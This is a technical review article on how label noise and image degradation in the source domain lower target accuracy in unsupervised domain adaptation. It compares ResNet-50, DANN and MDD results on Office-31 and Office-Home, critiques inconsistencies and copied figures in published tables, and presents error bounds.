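# How corrupted source data lowers accuracy in domain adaptation: label noise, feature noise and both together

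## What is corrupted source data, and how is its effect on another domain measured?

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from a labelled collection of data, the source domain, and then has to work on a different-looking collection, the target domain, which usually has no labels. Most methods assume that the source has correct labels and intact inputs. Data from search engines or crowd-labelling platforms often break that assumption, and since around 2019 researchers have measured how much this lowers accuracy on the target.

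Source data can have label noise, feature noise or both. With label noise, an example has the wrong class label, such as a photograph of a stapler labelled "mug". With feature noise, the input itself is degraded, for instance by blur. In *Transferable Curriculum for Weakly-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Cao and colleagues (2019) set up the experiments that most later work copies. The source in these experiments has one or both kinds of noise, and the target is clean.

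### From shop photographs to webcam photographs

Nearly every study includes a task in which a model learns from about 2,800 product photographs from amazon.com, each labelled as one of 31 kinds of object, such as "stapler", "mug" or "desk lamp". The model must then name the same kinds of object in 795 webcam photographs. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues collected both sets for *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010). The amazon.com photographs typically have studio lighting and show the object from one standard viewpoint. The webcam photographs are 640 by 480 pixels and have visible noise and colour errors.

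These differences are an example of domain shift. Hoffman, Rodner and colleagues list many others in *Domain Adaptation Project*, including pose, background clutter, motion blur and camera characteristics. Several usually act together, and it may not be known which ones. Domain shift lowers accuracy even when all the labels are correct. Saenko and colleagues tested a simple classifier that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Trained on Amazon photographs, it correctly classified 33% of other Amazon photographs but only 3% of the webcam photographs, about the same as random guessing among 31 classes.

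Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to close this gap using unlabelled target images. The model trains on the labelled Amazon photographs and on the webcam photographs without their labels. Saenko and colleagues allowed their own method three labelled webcam images per category, but the studies of source corruption allow none. The experimenter then uses the withheld webcam labels to measure target accuracy, which is the share of target images that the model classifies correctly. The standard protocol trains on all the target images, so a method is scored on images it has already processed without their labels.

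The effect of corruption is the difference in target accuracy between training on the intact source and training on the corrupted source, with the method and the target images held fixed. *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments* (Han, Gui and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem formally. Corruption turns the source distribution Q into a noisy distribution Qₙ, and the target examples follow a distribution P. The learner receives labelled examples from Qₙ and unlabelled examples from P, has no access to Q, and aims to minimize expected error on P.

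### Three methods without a defence

To see what corruption does by itself, one needs methods that contain nothing to counter it. Three such undefended methods appear throughout the literature.

ResNet-50 is an image-recognition network with 50 layers. The experiments start with a version already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and train it further on the source. It doesn't use the target images before the test, so its results show the accuracy without adaptation. The adaptation methods are built on the same network, so "ResNet" in a results table means the version trained on the source only. Shu and colleagues add a small bottleneck layer and a new classifier on top, and retrain only the last block of the original network, because the datasets are small and the source is noisy. The earlier layers therefore keep what they learned from ImageNet whatever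 the source labels are, which gives even a method with no defence against noise a little protection.

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) adds a domain discriminator, a second, smaller classifier that takes the network's internal representation of an image (its features) and predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its error and simultaneously adjusts the feature extractor to raise that error, while a label classifier learns the object categories from the source. If this works, the discriminator can no longer tell the domains apart, and a classifier that fits the source features is more likely to fit the target features too. The discriminator's objective uses only domain labels and doesn't depend on whether an image's class label is correct, so DANN aligns the target with the entire source, including faulty examples.

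MDD, for margin disparity discrepancy, measures the gap between domains through two classifiers that share one feature extractor. The main classifier learns the source labels. For any given main classifier, the gap is the largest value that a second classifier can reach on the following quantity:

disagreement with the main classifier on the target − disagreement with the main classifier on the source

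The gap is large when a second classifier can agree with the main one on the source but contradict it on the target, because the source then leaves the target predictions undetermined. Training adjusts the second classifier to widen the gap and the feature extractor to narrow it. Disagreement is scored by a loss, which the second classifier incurs unless it favours the main classifier's choice over the alternatives by a set distance, called the margin. The second classifier is scored against the main classifier's predictions, so wrong source labels affect the measure indirectly, through what the main classifier has learned from them.

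Accuracy differs widely between the three methods even when the source is clean. *Dual-Correction Adaptation Network for Noisy Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Zheng and Chen, 2022) lists clean-source accuracies on the Amazon-to-webcam task of 68.4% for ResNet-50, 82.0% for DANN and 94.5% for MDD. ResNet-50 therefore gets 31.6% of the webcam images wrong without any injected corruption. Because of these differences, a low score after corruption means little until it is subtracted from the same method's clean score on the same task.

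### The three datasets

The Amazon and webcam photographs are from Office-31, whose third domain is pictures taken with a digital SLR camera (DSLR). Each ordered pair of domains is one transfer task, so a dataset with three domains has six tasks and one with four has twelve.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per domain | Transfer tasks | Source of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 | Amazon 2,817; Webcam 795; DSLR 498 | 6 | Injected by the experimenter |
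| Office-Home | 65 | Art 2,421; Clipart 4,379; Product 4,428; Real-World 4,357 | 12 | Injected by the experimenter |
| Bing-Caltech | 256 | Bing about 120,900; Caltech-256 about 31,300 (full collections) | 1 | Already present in the web images |

The Office-31 counts come from *Correlation-aware Adversarial Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (2019) and add up to 4,110. Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo report the same total in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (2014). Shu and colleagues give 4,652, the figure in the original 2010 description. That figure appears to include extra photographs of 17 specific products, such as one brand of instant coffee, that the 31-class task does not use.

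Label noise can leave few correctly labelled images per class in Office-31 because the dataset is small. Its DSLR domain has about 16 images per class, so at 40% label noise about 10 per class are still correctly labelled, compared with about 55 in Amazon. The share of wrong labels in a class also varies more by chance in DSLR. If each label flips independently with probability 0.4, a class of 16 images has roughly a one-in-seven chance of ending up with more wrong labels than right ones.

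The six tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Saenko and colleagues photographed the same five objects per category with the SLR camera and the webcam, so moving between these domains is mostly a change of camera. On clean data, Wang and colleagues list ResNet-50's accuracy as 99.3% from Webcam to DSLR and 60.7% from Webcam to Amazon. The averages in the published tables weight all six tasks equally, so high accuracy on the easy tasks can obscure a collapse on the hard ones.

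Venkateswara and colleagues built Office-Home for *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) because they considered older collections too small for deep learning. Its 65 classes are everyday objects. The Art domain contains sketches, paintings and ornaments; Clipart contains clip art; Product contains shop pictures from amazon.com without backgrounds; and Real-World contains ordinary photographs. The per-domain counts in the table are from *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) and sum to 15,585. Other publications count 15,588 or 15,599, a difference too small to affect any result. The collectors filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content, and later studies treat the labels as clean. Not all the images are sharp, though, and the smallest in Clipart measures 18 by 18 pixels. The smallest class in Art has 15 images.

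Bing-Caltech is the only one of the three datasets with real errors. For *Exploiting weakly-labeled Web images to improve object classification*, Bergamo and Torresani (2010) searched Bing for images using the 256 category names of Caltech-256, an established collection of labelled photographs, and labelled each result with its search term. They left the search terms unchanged even where a better phrase would have given cleaner results, and removed near-duplicates of Caltech-256 images to keep the test fair. Their main experiments used the top 300 results per category, but the full collection is larger. The training and test counts in *Accelerated kernel discriminant analysis* (2015) add up to about 120,900 Bing images, and Tommasi and colleagues found between 197 and 593 per class. Shu and colleagues give no count for the version they used. Their set-up always uses Bing as the source and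 Caltech-256 as the target, and includes no corrected copy of the Bing labels. It can therefore be used to compare methods, but not to measure how much accuracy is lost to the label errors.

### Where the errors come from

Bing image search produced wrong labels without any human error. A search for "hawksbill" returned both the sea turtle and a crag in Arkansas with the same name. "Tricycle" returned three-wheeled motorcycles, although motorcycles are a separate class in Caltech-256. Other results were cartoons of the object, or photographs in which a person's face took up much of the frame. Bergamo and Torresani point out that such mistakes tend to form coherent groups, such as a cluster of crags among the hawksbill images, which makes them harder to detect than scattered errors.

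Shu and colleagues list mistakes in manual annotation, careless tagging on social media and bias in crowd-sourcing systems as sources of wrong labels. Research datasets contain errors too. Tommasi and colleagues found two snowboards labelled "skateboard" in SUN, a large collection of annotated scenes. Feature noise comes from blur, occlusion, overlapping objects and poor cameras. The webcam images in Office-31 are already somewhat degraded in this way, so the distinction between feature noise and ordinary domain shift is partly a matter of definition. The experiments can separate the two clearly only because the experimenters add the noise themselves.

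### The corruption recipe

Office-31 and Office-Home are nearly clean, so Shu and colleagues corrupt them artificially. They take their protocol from the work on MentorNet, a 2018 method for learning from wrong labels. It has one setting, the noise level p, and three variants:

- Label corruption: with probability p, an image's label changes to a class drawn uniformly at random.
- Feature corruption: with probability p, an image undergoes Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel into its neighbours, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.
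- Mixed corruption: each image undergoes label corruption with probability p/2 and, independently, feature corruption with probability p/2.

Experimenters corrupt only the source domain, which is Amazon in the task from Amazon to Webcam and Webcam in the reverse task. The target data stays unchanged, so a fall in target accuracy cannot come from corrupted test images or labels.

The recipe specifies how many images are corrupted but not how severely. Shu and colleagues do not state the width of the blur or the density of the black and white pixels, and neither do Han and colleagues, who restate the recipe. The instructions with Shu and colleagues' public code do not help, because they are for two tasks with 40% label noise, Amazon to Webcam and Amazon to DSLR. "40% feature corruption" is therefore a less exact description than "40% label corruption". Wang and colleagues add a further ambiguity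 by describing pixels as corrupted with probability p, although their formal definition applies the probability to whole images.

The recipe also simplifies by corrupting labels and images independently, so a blurred photograph is no more likely than a sharp one to have a wrong label. In real data the two faults can be linked, because people and machines misread bad pictures. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) builds on this link by using degraded images to generate uncertain labels.

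### What a noise level means in numbers

The stated percentage means something different in the mixed variant than in the other two. "40% mixed corruption" means 20% label corruption and 20% feature corruption. An image has neither fault with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly one with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 (split evenly between wrong labels and degraded pixels), and both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So 36% of the images are faulty, not 40%.

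Wang and colleagues test Office-Home under "160% mixed corruption", which means that 80% of the images have wrong labels and 80% have degraded pixels. By the same calculation, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the images have neither fault, and 64% have both. The mixed scale runs to 200%, where every image would have both.

| Stated noise level | Wrong labels | Degraded images | Untouched | One fault | Both faults |
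|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% label | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% feature | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% mixed | 20% | 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 80% mixed | 40% | 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 160% mixed | 80% | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

These shares are expected values and count every changed label as wrong. At 40% corruption, 40% of labels are therefore wrong in the label variant, but only 20% in the mixed variant, so a method's better result under the mixed variant doesn't show that damaged images help. Measuring what image damage adds to 40% wrong labels would require comparing 40% label corruption with 80% mixed corruption.

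With Amazon as the source, 40% mixed corruption leaves about 1,800 of 2,817 images untouched and gives about 110 both label and feature noise. With the Art domain of Office-Home as the source, 160% mixed corruption leaves about 97 untouched images for 65 classes, or one and a half per class. About 480 images, a little over seven per class, keep their correct label, but most of these are degraded.

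Even so, the correct class is still the most common label for each object. When 80% of labels move evenly to 64 other classes, each wrong class receives 1.25% of the images of a given object, and the true class keeps 20%. At 40% label corruption on Office-31, each wrong class receives 1.3% and the true class keeps 60%. These errors are spread across all the wrong classes, whereas the errors in the "hawksbill" images, which mix turtles and crags, concentrate on one alternative.

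Shu and colleagues change a corrupted label to "a random class", and Han and colleagues use nearly the same words. If the draw includes the original class, some labels stay the same. With 31 classes, this happens in one draw out of 31 on average, so the real share of wrong labels at p = 0.4 is 0.4 × 30/31, or 38.7%. For Amazon's 2,817 labels, that is about 36 fewer wrong labels than if the original class were excluded. On the 65 classes of Office-Home, the real share is 39.4%. Later papers exclude the original class. Wang and colleagues specify "other" classes, and Zhi, Zhuo and Wang (2024), in *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments*, flip a label only to one of the remaining C − 1 classes, where C is the number of classes. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the same rule in a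 related problem, where the target domain is unavailable during training.

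## How much target accuracy is lost, and how reliable are the figures?

When 40% of the source labels are wrong, average target accuracy on Office-31 falls by about 29 percentage points for ResNet-50, 25 for DANN and 17 for MDD. Degrading 40% of the source images costs ResNet-50 and MDD only three or four points. These figures come from comparing results in different papers, which used different training methods.

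| Source data | ResNet-50 | Loss | DANN | Loss | MDD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | – | 82.2 | – | 88.9 | – |
| 40% label corruption | 47.5 | 28.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 71.9 | 17.0 |
| 40% feature corruption | 72.5 | 3.6 | 69.6 | 12.6 | 85.8 | 3.1 |
| 40% mixed corruption | 59.3 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 15.8 | 81.0 | 7.9 |

The accuracies are percentages, averaged over the six Office-31 tasks. Shu and colleagues published the corrupted results for ResNet-50 and DANN, and Han and colleagues added those for MDD. The clean results come from older papers. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports those for ResNet-50 and DANN. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MDD, reports that method's clean result.

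The mixed condition has half as many label errors as the label condition, and its accuracy losses are roughly half as large (59% for ResNet-50 and 46% for MDD).

MDD loses fewer percentage points of accuracy than ResNet-50 under label corruption, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. MDD's error rate rises from 11.1% to 28.1%, a factor of 2.5, while ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to 52.5%, a factor of 2.2.

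### Losses on individual tasks

The averages cover tasks with very different losses. The next table shows the effect of 40% label corruption on each one.

| Task | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted | Loss | MDD, clean | MDD, corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to Webcam | 68.4 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 19.8 |
| Amazon to DSLR | 68.9 | 47.1 | 21.8 | 93.5 | 76.7 | 16.8 |
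| Webcam to Amazon | 60.7 | 33.0 | 27.7 | 72.2 | 55.1 | 17.1 |
| Webcam to DSLR | 99.3 | 68.0 | 31.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 10.8 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 62.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 74.6 | 54.3 | 20.3 |
| DSLR to Webcam | 96.7 | 58.8 | 37.9 | 98.4 | 81.6 | 16.8 |

For ResNet-50, the loss grows as the source gets smaller. It averages 21.5 points with Amazon as the source, 29.5 with Webcam and 34.7 with DSLR, perhaps because the smaller domains have few correctly labelled images left per class. However, source size is not the only difference, because the two tasks between Webcam and DSLR start near 100% and have further to fall. MDD shows no such trend, with average losses of 18.3, 14.0 and 18.6 points for the same three sources.

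Under mixed corruption, ResNet-50 loses 24.8 points from DSLR to Amazon but gains 0.4 points from Amazon to DSLR, where its published accuracy is 68.9% with a clean source and 69.3% with a corrupted one. With feature corruption alone, its accuracy on the latter task is even higher, at 73.0%. These gains are a first sign that the clean and corrupted results are not comparable.

### From 20% to 60% wrong labels on Office-Home

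*Robust domain adaptation with noisy and shifted label distribution* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists results for all twelve Office-Home tasks at 20%, 40% and 60% label noise, which show how the loss grows with the amount of noise. The undefended methods it tests include the Deep Adaptation Network (DAN), which aligns the two domains without a discriminator, by matching statistics of their features. The clean column below comes from the tables of Zhang and colleagues.

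| Method | Clean | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 56.3 | 55.8 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| DANN | 57.6 | 47.8 | 44.6 | 36.3 |
| MDD | 68.1 | 51.3 | 49.1 | 36.9 |

DAN and MDD each lose about 14 points between 20% and 60% label noise. From the first 20%, however, DAN appears to lose only half a point and MDD 16.8. MDD then loses 2.2 points between 20% and 40% noise and 12.2 between 40% and 60%. It is hard to think of a mechanism by which 20% label noise would barely affect DAN but lower MDD's accuracy by 17 points, when both respond about equally to further noise. More likely, the figures in the clean column come from a different training set-up.

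The 20% column also appears to contain an error. On the Art to Real-World task, DANN scores 31.3% at 20% noise but 57.2% at 40%, while DAN and MDD score 68.1% and 64.9% at 20%. This may be a copying error, because the same value, 31.34, appears in DANN's results at 60% noise for the neighbouring Art to Product task. If the true value is around 60%, DANN's average at 20% noise is about 50.2% instead of 47.8%, and it loses about 14 points between 20% and 60% noise, similar to the other two methods.

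The 40% results may come from different runs than the 20% and 60% results. Li and colleagues print two decimals throughout, but at 40% noise every result of DAN, DANN and MDD on the nine tasks whose target is not Art has a zero as its second decimal. The results at 20% and 60% do not show this pattern. It would occur if someone had copied the 40% results for those nine tasks from a table with one decimal and run only the three Art tasks afresh. If the 40% results come from other runs, the small change from 20% to 40% for MDD is partly an artefact. On the Real-World to Clipart task, MDD even improves from 34.9% to 37.4% when the noise doubles.

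Li and colleagues' Office-Home table for 40% mixed corruption covers only the same nine tasks, leaving out the three with Art as the target. This omission is the only reason their average for MDD is 57.8% while Han and colleagues' is 56.0%. The nine individual results are identical in both papers.

### The clean results come from other experiments

The ResNet-50 results on Office-Home are the clearest sign of a mismatch. Trained on the source only, the model averages 46.1% with a clean source and 47.6% with 40% mixed corruption (wrong labels and blurred images). Accuracy rises on eight of the twelve tasks, including by 11.9 points from Clipart to Product and 10.1 from Clipart to Real-World. No real effect of corruption explains these gains.

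Differences in the training procedures could explain the results. Long and colleagues trained the whole pretrained network further on the source, with a learning rate ten times higher for the new classifier than for the lower layers. Shu and colleagues retrained only the last block. Keeping the earlier ImageNet layers should help most when the target consists of photographs, as ImageNet mostly does, and least when it consists of drawings. Accuracy falls on all three tasks with Clipart as the target and rises on eight of the other nine, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

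On Office-Home under 40% mixed corruption, DANN's accuracy falls from 57.6% to 47.6% and MDD's from 68.1% to 56.0%. The same doubt about the clean results applies here, but these losses are too large for that doubt to turn them into gains.

A clean result from the same set-up would show how much accuracy is lost to corruption, but few have been published. Shu and colleagues tested their methods without noise but published those results only as a plotted curve. For DANN on the task from Amazon to Webcam, Han and colleagues list 85.5% without noise and 71.3% with 40% feature noise, and the second figure is the one Shu and colleagues had published. The usual clean result for DANN on this task is 82.0%. The loss from feature corruption is therefore 14.2 points against Han and colleagues' clean result and 10.7 against the usual one. Using Han and colleagues' clean result also raises the estimated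 loss from 40% label corruption on this task from 20.8 points to 24.3.

Later clean results are higher too. *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists Office-31 averages of 80.35% for a ResNet-50 trained on the source only, 86.33% for DANN and 89.23% for MDD. The source-only average is more than four points above the usual reference, and the gap on the Amazon-to-DSLR task is 12 points (81.1% against 68.9%). If these results replace the old clean ones, the estimated losses change as follows.

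| Condition | ResNet-50 loss, old reference | New reference | MDD loss, old reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% label corruption | 28.6 | 32.9 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| 40% feature corruption | 3.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 40% mixed corruption | 16.8 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

The right-hand figures show how much the estimated losses depend on the choice of reference. They are not corrections, because the newer reference matches the corrupted runs no better than the old one does. With the newer reference, ResNet-50's estimated loss from label corruption grows by about a seventh, and its loss from feature corruption more than doubles.

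A method's accuracy also depends on its settings. When Zhang and colleagues varied only MDD's margin factor, its average accuracy on Office-31 ranged from 87.6% to 88.9%. The published result uses a factor of 4. Han and colleagues set the corresponding factor to 3 in their own method. If they also used 3 for their MDD baseline, the clean result to compare it with would be 88.5%.

The source data treated as clean may already contain faults. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) has a figure captioned "Noisy images from the Office-31 dataset". Any such faults lower the clean result, so the measured loss is the effect of additional corruption.

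### Repeated figures and failed replications

Han and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Zhi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all reprint results for corrupted Office-31 that Shu and colleagues published in 2019, unchanged to the last decimal. The agreement between these papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

Wang and colleagues write that they implemented the comparison methods themselves. However, six of the methods in their Office-31 table also appear in the earlier paper's, and all 108 task results for these methods under label, feature and mixed corruption are identical. Retraining on newly corrupted data would almost certainly have changed some of them. Zhi and colleagues also include the old results in their table, although they use a slightly different rule for flipping labels.

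Papers in this field often reprint baseline figures, which does no harm if readers can trace each number. *Shuffle PatchMix Augmentation with Confidence-Margin Weighted Pseudo-Labels for Enhanced Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, names the source of each baseline figure that it takes from a later work instead of the original paper.

In *GearNet*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2022) reran the methods on Office-31 and obtained much lower accuracies at 40% label noise. They included TCL, Shu and colleagues' defence, which trains only on source examples that the model fits easily and that resemble the target.

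| Method, Office-31, 40% label noise | Shu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| DAN | 55.0 | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| DANN | 57.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| TCL | 76.6 | 42.0 | 34.6 |

The gap for TCL is larger than the loss that 40% label noise causes for ResNet-50 in the standard table. TCL leads DANN by 19.3 points in the 2019 results and by 1.4 points in the replication. Xie and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), which may explain part of the difference because long training gives a network more time to fit wrong labels. Neither paper contains an experiment that isolates the cause.

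The results also disagree on Office-Home. At 20% label noise, Xie and colleagues report 33.1% accuracy for DAN, while Li and colleagues report 55.8%. For DANN they report 38.7% and 47.8%, although the 47.8% includes the suspicious entry.

It also affects GearNet itself, a defence in which two models train each other. The paper that introduced GearNet reports an average of 45.1% for its best version on Office-31 at 40% noise, while Li and colleagues report 76.7%. But their six task results for GearNet average only 75.5%. The printed average equals the result for the first task, so it is probably another copying slip. GearNet is 0.1 points above TCL by the printed average, but about a point below it by the task results.

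Zhi et al. and Li et al. both tested on Office-Home with 40% label noise. The table includes RDA, a defence by Han et al. that removes source examples with suspect labels before adaptation.

| Method, Office-Home, 40% label noise | Zhi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 41.9 | 44.6 | 2.7 |
| MDD | 53.5 | 49.1 | 4.4 |
| TCL | 44.1 | 38.3 | 5.8 |
| RDA | 51.9 | 53.9 | 2.0 |

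These gaps are smaller, but they still change the ranking. MDD, which has no defence against corruption, beats RDA by 1.6 points in one paper and loses to it by 4.8 in the other. The printed TCL average of 44.1% also doesn't match the twelve task results in its row, which average 41.1%. Using 41.1% reduces the gap between the papers to 2.8 points and places TCL just below DANN.

Averages can also agree by accident. The two papers' results for TCL differ by up to 17 points on individual tasks, but in both directions, so most of the differences cancel in the average. For example, the two reported accuracies are 61.4% and 44.5% from Art to Real-World, and 16.1% and 32.6% from Clipart to Art.

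Other errors are easier to spot. Wang and colleagues print 51.2% for a clean ResNet-50 from Real-World to Clipart, where the original table has 41.2%. Their average of 46.1% is correct only with the original value. Xie and colleagues give ResNet-50 an average of 40.0% at 40% noise, but its results on the six tasks average 39.0%. At 80% label noise, Li and colleagues list RDA at 0.1% on both tasks with DSLR as the source. Both results are far below random guessing and look like failed runs or misprints. They pull RDA's average down to 24.0%.

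### Repeated runs and the choice of settings

Corrupted data adds randomness because each run can flip different labels, so corrupted experiments should ideally be repeated more often than clean ones. However, error ranges are reported more fully for clean data. Long and colleagues averaged three clean runs and Zhang and colleagues five, and both give an error range for each Office-31 task, mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Shu and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Zhi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues print no error ranges in their tables for corrupted data.

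Xie and colleagues are the exception, having repeated every experiment with five random seeds and reported standard deviations. At 40% label noise on Office-31, the standard deviations on individual tasks are 1.3 to 2.1 points for DANN and 1.0 to 2.7 for TCL. The value printed beside each six-task average is the mean of the six standard deviations, which overstates the uncertainty of the average if the tasks vary independently. In that case, the six-task average from a single DANN run would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such methods would have one of about 1 point. A two-point gap between single-run averages would then be about two standard deviations, near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce.

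The small targets add further uncertainty. DSLR has 498 photographs, so each one is worth 0.2 points of accuracy. A method that is right 70% of the time would score within about two points of 70% on most samples of that size, but could be further off on some. This matters less for comparing two methods on the same images than for estimating how a method would do on new ones.

Choosing settings is also difficult, because unsupervised domain adaptation has no target labels for comparing them. Long and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used importance-weighted cross-validation, which measures error on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those likely in the target. This needs only source labels, but in a corrupted source some of the held-out labels are wrong too. Random flips lower the measured accuracy of all settings and make the comparison less precise, though they don't necessarily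 change which setting scores best.

Shu and colleagues chose TCL's cut-off for discarding examples by cross-validation on one task, then reused it for all other tasks in the same dataset at the same noise level. They do not say which domain's labels they used for the cross-validation. Han and colleagues object that a fixed cut-off chosen this way is impractical, because no labelled target data is available. Their own method has settings that depend on the noise rate, which they know because they added the noise. They argue that existing techniques can estimate the rate when it is unknown. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in most tasks by treating the same share of examples, the 8% with the lowest loss, as trustworthy.

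Some results depend on target labels more directly. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports the highest test accuracy each method reached, which is optimistic because identifying that peak requires target labels. The study usefully varies the noise within one set-up, using 100 ImageNet classes and five strengths of Gaussian noise. When the source is noisy and the target is clean, accuracy falls as the noise gets stronger. Deep CORAL, which aligns correlations between features, loses more than 10% between the fourth and fifth strengths.

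### Which conclusions hold

The clean results do not affect the order of the three conditions, because each method's corrupted results come from a single paper. For both ResNet-50 and MDD, accuracy is lowest under label corruption, higher under mixed corruption and highest under feature corruption on all six Office-31 tasks. Average accuracy for ResNet-50 is 11.8 points higher under mixed than label corruption, and another 13.2 points higher under feature corruption. For MDD, these gaps are 9.1 and 4.8 points. The averages for the other undefended methods that Shu and colleagues tested follow the same order.

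The rough size of the label-noise loss is also reliable. At 40% label noise on Office-31, ResNet-50, DANN and MDD lose between about 17 and 33 points, depending on the method and the clean reference. Using the lower accuracies from Xie and colleagues would make the loss larger. In their own results, which all come from one set-up, accuracy falls by about 15 points for ResNet-50 and DANN when label noise rises from 20% to 40%. On Office-Home, the same three methods lose between about 13 and 19 points at 40% noise, while DAN is an outlier with a loss of 5.7.

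The small losses from feature corruption are much less certain. For ResNet-50, the loss could be 4 points or 8. Rankings based on differences of a point or two are even less reliable. For example, under 40% mixed corruption on Office-31, MDD, which has no defense against corruption, scores 81.0% and TCL scores 81.5%. The published data are not enough to tell which is better.

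## Why do wrong source labels harm predictions in another domain?

Random label flips do not change which classifier has the lowest error on the source domain, so with unlimited data they would do little harm. The accuracy losses on Office-31 and Office-Home come largely from limited data, in particular from networks fitting individual wrong labels. Flips that turn one class into a single similar class are more harmful, because at high rates they change which classifier is best.

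### An upper bound on target error

Han and colleagues analyse the problem with an upper bound. It states that a classifier's error on the target is at most its error on the noisy source, plus the discrepancy between the two domains, plus the error of the best joint classifier. In symbols:

E(P, h) ≤ E(Qₙ, h) + |D(Qₙ, h, g) − D(P, h, g)| + λ

E(P, h) is the target risk, the share of target examples that classifier h gets wrong. E(Qₙ, h) is the share of noisy source examples for which h's prediction differs from the given label. D is the share of examples on which two classifiers disagree. The classifier g has the lowest total error across the two domains, and λ is that total, E(Qₙ, g) + E(P, g).

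The proof uses the triangle inequality twice:

1. If h misclassifies a target example, then either g misclassifies it too or the two classifiers disagree. So E(P, h) ≤ E(P, g) + D(P, h, g).
2. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the absolute difference between them, which is the discrepancy.
3. On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them differs from the given label. So D(Qₙ, h, g) ≤ E(Qₙ, h) + E(Qₙ, g).

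Substituting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives the bound.

Label noise affects the noisy source risk and λ because both compare predictions with the given labels. For fixed h and g, it doesn't affect the discrepancy, which compares only two classifiers' predictions. Han and colleagues argue that degraded images mainly affect the discrepancy.

An upper bound limits the error, but a higher bound does not show that the error has risen. When 40% of source labels are flipped uniformly at random, even a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of them. The noisy source risk and λ are then each at least 0.4, so the bound is at least 0.8. MDD's measured target error on Office-31 at this noise level is 28%, well below this bound. At 50% flips the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the error.

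The same proof works with the clean source Q in place of Qₙ, because label flips leave the images unchanged. If a model trained on wrong labels still predicted the true source classes, the bound with Q would be as low as without noise. The harm therefore depends on whether the wrong labels change what the model learns.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) derives a lower bound on any learner's error from U, the average uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing the data. With k > 2 classes and U measured in bits, the error is at least (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1). For example, with 31 classes and three bits of uncertainty, the same as among eight equally likely labels, the error is at least about 41%. The theorem assumes that a labelling function produces the source labels, so it does not measure the effect of random label flips.

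### Uniform flips keep the ranking of classifiers

To calculate how uniform label flips affect the source risk, suppose a classifier gets a share R of the source images wrong according to the true labels. Each label flips with probability ρ to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely.

- Where the classifier is right, its prediction differs from the given label only if the label has flipped. The probability of this is ρ.
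- Where the classifier is wrong, its prediction matches the given label only if the flip lands on the same wrong class. The probability of this is ρ/(K − 1).

Adding the two cases gives:

noisy risk = (1 − R) × ρ + R × (1 − ρ/(K − 1)) = ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × R

With the 31 classes of Office-31 and a flip rate of 40%, the noisy risk is 0.4 + 0.587 × R, where R is the clean risk. A classifier with a clean error of 10% has a noisy error of 45.9%, and one with a clean error of 20% has a noisy error of 51.7%, so the better classifier still has the lower error. The order would reverse only at flip rates above (K − 1)/K, which is 96.8% for K = 31 classes.

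| Classes | Flip rate | Noisy risk | A 10-point gap in clean error becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 20% | 0.2 + 0.793 × R | 7.9 points |
| 31 | 40% | 0.4 + 0.587 × R | 5.9 points |
| 31 | 60% | 0.6 + 0.380 × R | 3.8 points |
| 65 | 80% | 0.8 + 0.188 × R | 1.9 points |

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the best classifier stays the best under uniform label flips for any symmetric loss. A loss is symmetric if its values over all K possible labels always add up to the same constant. Two examples are the error rate and the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the label.

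Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for networks, is not symmetric. Its penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability of the given label approaches zero, so a confident correct prediction incurs a very large loss when the label is wrong. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network would still predict the true class even if 40% of labels were flipped uniformly. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies, and the true class would still be the most frequent label.

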